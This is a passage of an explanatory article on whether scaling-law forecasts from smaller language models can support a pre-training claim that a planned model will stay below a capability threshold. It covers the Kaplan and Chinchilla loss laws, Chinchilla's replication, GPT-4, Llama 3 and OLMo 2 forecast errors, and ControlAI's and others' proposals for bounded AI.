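# Predicting an AI model's capabilities before training, and whether the forecast can support a claimed limit

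## What is claimed when a developer says a planned model will stay below a capability level?

Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to estimate how well a much larger and more expensive model should perform. The forecast helps them decide whether the large model is worth the cost. Some campaigners and legislators now want assurance, before training starts, that a planned model will stay below a stated level of ability. A forecast from smaller models is an obvious form of evidence. How much it could prove depends on what the assurance covers, which in turn depends on how a language model gets its abilities.

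### How developers make and measure a language model

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds it text from an enormous collection. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a word or part of one), and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The model's average error at this task is its loss, calculated as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. Lower loss is better: a model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, compared with about 1.39 if the probability were always one quarter. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training,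 counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow requests. Post-training covers all later training, including instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to succeed at tasks it attempted. In deployment, the developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a terminal where it can run code, and may let it work for a long time before it answers. These later stages add ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers made significant gains over the preceding year with systems that use more computing power on intermediate steps before answering, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the same document, adds that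 work on improving models increasingly focuses on post-training.

Most people care about how a model performs on downstream tasks, such as writing a program or answering a medical question, rather than about loss for its own sake. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out its capabilities, since a better prompt, a tool or some extra training can turn a failure into a success. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists "full capability elicitation" as one of these elements, meaning that companies say they intend to test models in a way that does not underestimate them.

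A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller models, that relates loss (or sometimes a score) to model size, data or compute. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain that forecasting is hard because particular abilities can appear without warning, even though loss falls predictably enough for developers to plan investments around it. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average.

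### What a bound claim covers

A bound claim is a statement that an AI system cannot or will not exceed a declared capability level. This level, called the capability threshold, can be a test score or a described ability, such as breaking into a defended computer network. Here, the developer makes the claim before training the system.

A complete claim that a planned model will stay below a capability level might be that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP on a listed set of data will not be able to break into a defended company network unaided, whatever tools or further training anyone gives it over the next two years. It would also put the chance of being wrong below one in a thousand. It is easy to leave out one of these parts, and readers may not notice that the claim is then weaker. For example, a claim that omits tools and further training covers only the original model without tools, and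 hardly anyone will use it that way.

Companies more often make such claims about models they can already test. For example, METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the leaders, has the developer declare that its models are behind the general frontier of early 2024. The developer also declares that its models score substantially lower than that period's leading models and human experts on dangerous-capability benchmarks that are inexpensive to run, and that it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data. The developer can't measure those scores until it has a model, though it knows its training data in advance.

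Even after training, a test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a failed test doesn't show that it is unable to, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt or given it too little time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on ability, and warns that real-world use may bring out significantly higher performance than controlled tests do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers who released new models with additional safeguards because, even with the finished models to examine, they could not confidently rule out that the models might help novices develop weapons. A developer who claims a limit before training faces the same difficulty without a model to examine.

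A limit on what a system is *allowed* to do differs from a limit on its capabilities. An operator can withhold a password, block a website or have a person approve each action. These may be sensible precautions, but they don't change what the system is able to do. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of the video game AI Dungeon, whose makers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 further training for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities through a product meant for one purpose.

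### Who asks for advance limits

The most direct demand comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans across a general range of tasks. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes one licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and another for applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for applications that add no significant capability. It also proposes several prohibitions that would apply even below the regulator's thresholds. One of these, "No Unbounded AIs", would bar anyone from developing or deploying an AI system without a safety case, which ControlAI explains as a robust argument for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern. The term "safety case" comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives,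 arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, starts from the premise that nobody can currently predict the intelligence of an advanced AI before building it. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director, explained the reasoning in an October 2024 interview about the plan, Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that engineers calculate how many cars a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and may still be discovering new capabilities a year later. Miotti grants that scaling laws help, but he calls them empirical observations with no underlying theory, and points out that people who know them well still cannot say at what scale a model will code or persuade at a given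 human level. The international safety report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, also describes the way models acquire new capabilities as often difficult to predict, "even for developers".

Miotti's examples of systems that already meet the standard are narrow. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, outputs nothing else, so its makers can be confident that it will not hack anything. Their confidence rests on the form of the output, not on extrapolation from smaller models. A language model outputs text, which may be computer code or a chemical recipe, so its developers cannot rely on the form of its output in the same way. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound general systems too, for instance by guaranteeing that a model had no chemistry in its training data and had not worked any out from the rest.

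ControlAI's wording leaves open what a developer must show and when. An argument that an AI *won't use* a capability could rest on safeguards, without showing that the capability is absent. The deadline also varies. The rule covers development as well as deployment, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would have companies make their demonstration before they run an AI, and Miotti at one point asks only for an answer before deployment. A developer has to make a bound claim before training only on the strictest reading, where it must show before development begins that the AI will lack the capability.

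*Bounded AI might be viable*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, presents a similar idea. Its author, Mateusz, wrote it at the research group Convergence Analysis. He defines an Unbounded AI as one for which people cannot justify upper bounds on capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. A system could therefore be harmless and still count as unbounded. The alternative is to aim for a "Goldilocks Zone", where systems are strong enough in some domain to deliver much of the benefit that people hope for from superintelligence, but too weak elsewhere to be dangerous. One example is a laboratory assistant that reads the literature, then designs and runs drug experiments, but has little grasp of human psychology and lacks the computer skills to copy itself elsewhere. Where the bound is uncertain, Mateusz also wants people to be able to interrupt the system in time. The post lists how to put the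 bound in place as its first open question.

Definitions by capability have since appeared in draft legislation. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill drafted by ControlAI. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would curb the development of systems that can seriously damage national security through their capability to neutralise or circumvent human authorities. Its prospects are poor. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked for government backing, but that the government thinks a ban is the wrong approach. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw any system whose abilities equal or surpass those of people over a wide range of tasks, and any that "can easily be modified" to reach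 that level. Anyone who has to obey a ban on *developing* such a system needs to know before training whether the ban will cover it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, had already called for developers to make roughly this kind of determination.

### The four steps of the argument

A developer who uses forecasts from smaller models as evidence for the full claim about breaking into networks has to argue as follows.

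1. From compute to loss: with the planned compute and data, the model's loss will be no lower than some value *L*.
2. From loss to task scores: a model with a loss no lower than *L* will score no higher than *S* on a chosen benchmark.
3. From task scores to the capability of concern: a model that scores no higher than *S* cannot break into a defended network.
4. From the trained model to the model after every later improvement: no further training, tool, prompt or longer running time will lift it over the threshold.

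Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. For example, a better training recipe achieves a lower loss with the same compute. Miotti cites the switch to the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a revised rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which brought large improvements without requiring more compute.

The loss forecast may also be perfect and the score forecast badly off. Ganguli and colleagues point to Gopher, a DeepMind language model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full version with 280 billion scored 60%. With a family of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem went from 6% to 13% when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small increases over the previous two orders of magnitude. (Researchers dispute how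 many of these "emergent abilities" are truly abrupt.)

The benchmark may also be a poor measure of what people fear. A test of hacking skill includes only the exercises its designers thought of, and a real network may be open to an approach that nobody tested. The international safety report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the general problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

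Even a correct claim of this kind describes only the model as it leaves training. Mateusz distinguishes the model from the joint system, which also includes the software around it, and notes that a model's capabilities may expand once someone places it in an "agent scaffolding" that lets it act in many steps. It is the joint system that affects the world. Sanders and Casar would write a version of this concern into law with their phrase about easy modification.

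If any step fails, the developer no longer has grounds for saying that the model will stay below the threshold, because before training there is no other evidence. The model may still stay below it by a wide margin. Even if each of the four steps has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the probability that all four hold is only 0.95^4, or about 81%.

### Why a good forecast is not yet an upper limit

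Forecasters usually report a central estimate, which is too low about as often as it is too high. Such an estimate suits a company deciding whether to pay for a training run. It is the wrong number to support a claim that a model will stay below a capability level, because underestimates are the only errors that can make that claim false.

Suppose the forecast score is 40%, and the errors in earlier forecasts of the same kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The finished model then has a one in two chance of scoring above 40%, about a one in six chance of scoring above 45%, and about a one in twenty chance of scoring above 48%. To reduce the risk of exceeding the limit to one in a thousand, the developer has to declare a limit of about 55%. Statisticians call this limit a one-sided prediction bound, a value that a future result should stay below with a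 stated probability if the fitted formula holds.

The danger lies in that last condition, because the bell curve is based only on how far earlier models fell from the fitted line, which doesn't show whether a much larger model will follow the line at all. Ganguli and colleagues report that every OpenAI GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. An upper limit computed from the scatter of those scores would have been very tight, but the model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

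## How accurately can a model's training loss be predicted?

Predicting loss from compute has the best record of the four steps. Before training the largest model in Delphi, an open series of language models, the Marin team registered a forecast of its final loss. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens (pieces of text). According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast used 1/300 of the compute of the training run and came within 0.2% of the result. OpenAI's earlier forecast for GPT-4 also came close. Other forecasts have missed by several per cent, which is a significant error for loss.

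### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, as long as the other quantities were not holding the model back. For model size the law is:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

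*L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only represent the vocabulary and word positions. *N_c* is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, that sets the height of the curve. The exponent sets how fast the loss falls, so doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent for compute is 0.050 when compute is divided between model size and data in the best way, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

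Under this formula, the loss would approach zero as the model grew, meaning the model would come close to predicting every token with certainty. That can't happen, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must level off eventually, though they saw no sign of it in their data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the levelling-off into the formula. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted:

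L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*N* is again the number of parameters, this time counting all of them, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The term *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss from limited training data. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The fitted values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

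*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable the text would be, on average, to a predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. Even that predictor couldn't be certain which name a novelist will give the next character. The value of *E* depends on the collection of text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

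Leaving out the floor, *E*, can make a forecast inaccurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested this on Pythia, a public family of models, and found that a power law without a floor underestimated the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50. Adding the floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6%.

### A worked example: Chinchilla and Gopher

DeepMind trained Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. To test their analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so both runs needed between 5 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

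For Chinchilla, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. The other terms can be calculated the same way.

| Model | Parameters (*N*) | Tokens (*D*) | *E* | Size term | Data term | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

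Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's greater size lowers its predicted loss by 0.03, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.09. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.94 (1.69 plus 0.25), no better than Chinchilla's.

The trained Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of books, code, scientific papers and web pages. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

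These results support the forecast that Chinchilla would outperform Gopher. They are weaker evidence for the predicted loss of 1.94, because the test texts differ from the training mix. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, so some of its lead may not be due to size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues add that some of the test passages were more likely to be in Chinchilla's training text, which was over four times as large as Gopher's. They also had only two large runs to compare, and none at intermediate scales.

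Gopher's loss was clearly not the lowest achievable with its compute, so a claimed limit that treated it as the minimum would have been wrong.

### Why the two studies divided compute differently

Gopher's balance of model size and training data followed the advice of the time. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Kaplan's team had found that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann's team put the exponent at about 0.50. Hoffmann's team estimated it by three methods. In one, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

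They suspected that the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of a run, but the earlier study had used one long schedule for every model, so shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first copied the 2020 set-up and got a value of *s* near the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed in each step). Then they changed one thing at a time. On a dataset of web pages called RefinedWeb, *s* moved as follows:

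- Copying the 2020 set-up gave 0.84.
- Counting the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token, brought it to 0.71. The 2020 study had left this layer out, which understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.
- Shortening the warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually, brought it to 0.60. The original warm-up lasted so long that small models reached their best stopping point before it ended.
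- Matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run, as DeepMind's team had suggested, changed it only to 0.57.
- Choosing the batch size, learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, without lowering the learning rate at the end at all.

The last layer, the warm-up and the untuned settings all distort the measurements for small models more than for large ones, which changes the slope of any line fitted to the results. This skewed the advice on how to allocate compute but had little effect on the forecast of loss. Porian and colleagues found that the original set-up made the small models' losses too high and their compute too low, and that the two errors nearly cancelled.

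They also checked their curve by training one larger model, with 901 million parameters and about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Its loss of 2.943 fell within the predicted trend. Only the fully tuned set-up gave a loss curve that extrapolated well.

### What the replication of Chinchilla found

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the formula itself in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They work at Epoch AI, a research group, and did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the data for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure.

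DeepMind's paper gave a confidence interval (a range meant to show how far an estimate could be off) of 0.454 to 0.455 for *s*, as calculated from the formula. Besiroglu and colleagues worked out that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors then explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made them look so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. The team had also refitted the formula to random samples of the runs to see how much the answer varied, but the program stopped early each time, so the answer hardly varied.

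The replication's own interval was roughly 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data with a different tool and got an interval about 0.045 wide, close to the replication's. It also confirmed that *s* is about 0.50, so DeepMind's main advice still holds.

The refit changed the constants more, giving 1.82 for *E*, 482 for *A*, 2,085 for *B*, 0.348 for *a* and 0.366 for *b*. The estimate of *B* is very imprecise, with a standard error of 1,293. The new constants make little difference to predictions near the original data. They give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, in the same order as before but closer together. The refit also implies an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants imply about 70.

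The forecasts from the two sets of constants diverge at larger scales. For a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 200 times Chinchilla's compute, the original constants give a loss of 1.80 and the refitted ones give 1.88. *E* is 1.82 in the refit, so under the refitted constants a model of any size would have a loss above 1.80.

### How large the errors are

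Testing a formula on models left out of the fit measures its accuracy better than confidence intervals do. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted formulas to 221 of the Chinchilla runs, all with at most 4 billion parameters, and used the formulas to predict the loss of 24 larger runs. The average error was between 0.8% and 1.3%, depending on the formula. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes its own formula, ran a similar test on 112 high-compute runs from another project. For runs with a near-ideal balance of model size and training data, the Chinchilla formula was off by 3.5% on average and the new formula by 0.9%.

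These percentages look small because most of the loss is the floor, *E*, which no amount of compute removes. Only about 0.25 of Chinchilla's 1.94 loss is above it. By the original formula, lowering the loss by 1% from there would take about 1.7 times the compute, and lowering it by 3.5% would take more than eight times. A developer whose forecast is 3.5% too high may end up with a model that, according to the forecast, would have needed about eight times the compute.

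Fitting the same formula to the same data can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard fitting procedure on four real series of models, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's Llama 3 runs. For each series, they then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most and least optimistic curves. Some of the spread came from the standard procedure stopping short of the best fit, as it had for Chinchilla. But in an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible gave results that differed by a factor of 75.

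The Delphi forecast covered a similar distance and came within 0.2%, so a well-run project can choose the right curve. But a developer can't tell from one success which of the equally good curves the next project will follow. The cautious choice for an upper limit on ability is the curve with the lowest loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm that finds the full range of these curves, provided the formula has the right shape.

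A developer can also check the forecast during the run. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that the final loss can generally be estimated from about a third of the way through training. This estimate comes too late to support a claim made before training, but early enough to stop a model heading for a lower loss than its developer declared.

### Forecasts from very small models

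Small models are cheap to train, but researchers have often found them a poor guide to large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning. They fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and tested them on models with 268 million. At each size they trained models with many different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), and they fitted the laws to the best results.

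With 4 configurations per model size, no law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was visible but predicted the larger models poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need so many attempts because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random configurations will miss that range about 72% of the time with the smaller model and 27% of the time with the larger. If the smallest models are the worst tuned, the fitted curve will be too steep and the forecast loss for a large model too low. This is the safer error for a claimed limit on capabilities, because it makes the planned model look stronger than it will be, but uneven tuning can also make the curve too shallow.

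Thorough tuning is practical at this scale because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. But long extrapolations are still unreliable with thorough tuning. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because small errors grew with distance and the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

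This problem arose in a comparison of two designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where the network rescales its internal values. Pre-norm did better at every size tested. When the researchers let each design have its own irreducible loss, the extended curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better. When they assumed a shared irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

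### What the formula holds fixed

A loss law describes a series of models that differ in size, amount of training data and compute but share the same mix of text, basic architecture and training recipe. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) distinguishes two sources of forecast error. Uncertainty about the law's exponent makes the forecast less precise the further it extends beyond the models used to fit the law. A change in the data mix or training method can also cause new models to follow a different curve.

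Some changes to a model or its training matter more than others. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. But all of the runs behind the Chinchilla formula saw less than one full pass of their training data, so a developer who runs short of text and repeats it many times is outside the conditions the formula was fitted to. The formula also predicts that the loss will keep falling as the model grows on a fixed dataset, whereas a network that is far too large for its data can start to memorise it and get worse at predicting new text.

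The training recipe is the hardest of these to keep fixed, because improving it is much of a developer's job. Hoffmann and colleagues urge future work to raise the exponents *a* and *b*, which would make the loss fall faster with size and data. Their formula estimates what one recipe will achieve with more compute. To use it for the first step of a bound claim, a developer would have to fix the recipe in advance and give up any improvement discovered before the run ends.

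Even with everything held fixed, no theorem guarantees that the curve continues. Kaplan and colleagues say they have no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and that this makes it hard to know when to trust the laws. Hoffmann and colleagues offer a partial argument for the shape of theirs, but the theory they draw on covers much simpler networks and suggests exponents of about one half, well above the 0.34 and 0.28 they measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes. In DeepMind's own data, lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the best runs had different slopes. Some researchers now fit curves with breaks in them.

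The 2020 laws contradict each other at large enough amounts of compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended adding data so slowly that the loss predicted by their compute law eventually falls below what their data law allows. They estimated that this happens at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and they expected their laws to fail at or before that point. Chinchilla came close to that amount of compute two years later, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is more than a hundred times that amount.

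Mathematically, a model's average loss on text it hasn't seen cannot be lower than the entropy of that text. Nobody knows the exact entropy, and knowing it would do little to help a developer promise that a model's ability will be limited, because a model that reached this minimum would predict text as well as possible.

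## Does a predicted loss show which tasks the model will be able to do?

A loss forecast estimates how well the planned model will predict text. Nobody writes safety limits in terms of loss, so the second step of the argument is to convert the predicted loss into a test score. Researchers can often do this to within a few percentage points if the planned model shares its training data and recipe with the small models used to make the forecast. On other tests, the score jumps, falls as models grow, or follows no trend, and it is hard to know beforehand which tests those will be.

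### Two ways to forecast a score

Most forecasters use compute to predict loss, then use loss to predict a test score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues describe a version of this method that the Allen Institute for AI developed for its open OLMo 2 models. They use the loss on the correct answers to a test's questions, which they call task loss, instead of the loss on general text. They fit a Chinchilla-style formula to the task loss of small models, then use it to predict the large model's task loss from its size and amount of training data.

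The second stage turns task loss into accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, using an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

*L* is the task loss, *L₀* is the loss at the middle of the curve, where the slope is steepest, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The constant *b* is the accuracy at the top of the curve, and *a* is the change from there to the bottom, which is negative. The curve flattens at both ends because a weak model can only guess and a strong one can't score above 100%.

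For the multiple-choice test MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues got *b* = 1.00, *a* = −0.74, *k* = 4.83 and *L₀* = 0.62. With these values, a task loss of 1.2 (in bits per byte of answer text) corresponds to an accuracy of 30%. Lowering the loss to 1.0 adds 6 percentage points. The next two reductions of 0.2 add 12 and 17 points, bringing the accuracy to 65%.

An error in the predicted task loss therefore matters most where the curve relating loss to accuracy is steep. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, has an especially steep curve. Near the middle of that curve, a 4% error in task loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

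Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. Their direct method, developed at Apple, goes straight from training compute *C* to accuracy *Q*:

Q = e^(−A/C^α)

*A* and *α* are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln *Q* by the same number. If that number were 2 and a model scored 4%, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise the score to 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. These scores also follow an S-shaped curve, but the formula needs only two constants, whereas the two-stage method needs nine.

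The short formula applies to a series of models with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, here 20. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues use a longer formula with separate terms for model size and data. Its predictions were off by 1.8 points on average for runs they had left out of the fit.

### Forecasts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two kinds of forecast that OpenAI made for GPT-4. One was of the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI based this forecast on smaller models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and made it shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at any partial results. It reported that the forecast was highly accurate.

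The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python program, and it used smaller models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. OpenAI registered the forecast before training finished, using only information from before training began. A power law linked compute directly to the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed.

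To estimate a pass rate, OpenAI needed each small model to solve the problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a close match for the third-easiest group and says that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It presents the comparison as a graph, without stating the predicted and actual values. (Over the whole test, GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%.)

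This was an impressive forecast of how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that small models could already solve occasionally. But a capability limit usually concerns tasks that the small models can't do at all, and OpenAI's method had to leave those tasks out.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-stage method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would do on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. For the first stage, Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much. Meta reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final result, but it too shows the size of the miss only in a graph. After post-training, the model scored 96.9%.

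The second stage required less extrapolation because Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to draw the curve from loss to accuracy. The largest of these had used about one-fiftieth of the new model's compute. A developer who has already trained a fairly large model can do the same, but one moving to a much larger scale for the first time has no model that would fall near the top of the curve. Also, when the predicted accuracy is close to 100%, the actual accuracy can't be much higher.

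Bhagia and colleagues give fuller results for OLMo 2. Their "model ladder" consists of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained for four different lengths of time. They used it to predict scores for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and another with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 1.3% of the compute used for the 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows the forecast errors for that model, first using task loss and then using loss on C4, a large collection of web pages.

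| Test | Actual score | Miss using task loss | Miss using web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51% | 0.3 points | 2.6 points |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 62% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 48% | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| ARC Easy | 87% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 63% | 11.1 | 2.5 |

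(The actual scores follow from the errors, which Bhagia and colleagues give both in points and as percentages, so they may be off by about a point.)

The MMLU forecast was almost exact, but the model scored 63% on ARC Challenge against a forecast of about 52%, and 87% on ARC Easy against a forecast of about 77%. In both cases the first stage overestimated the task loss, so the model was stronger than predicted, which is the dangerous direction of error for a claimed limit. Forecasting from web-text loss would have been much more accurate for those two tests and less accurate for the other six, but a developer would have had to choose between web-text loss and task loss before seeing the results.

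The errors were partly foreseeable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each test's task loss varied over the last ten saved versions of the largest of their small models. Tests with more variation tended to have larger errors in the second stage, with a correlation of about 0.8. But the task loss varied less for ARC Challenge than for CommonsenseQA, which had a much smaller final error.

The ladder's results also depend on how the testers pose the questions. Bhagia and colleagues had each model assign a probability to the full text of every answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Small models can only guess in this format, so their scores can't be used to predict a large model's score. The 7-billion-parameter model also guessed until about 70,000 steps into its 928,000-step training run, when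 its score rose rapidly.

Bhagia and colleagues predicted the final MMLU scores in the letter format to within half a point, but they needed results from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training run and the first quarter of the larger model's. A regulator could not have had this forecast before training began.

### How wrong answers weaken the link

Part of the difficulty comes from the way multiple-choice tests are marked. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy one step at a time:

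1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the answers on offer, so that their shares add up to one.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

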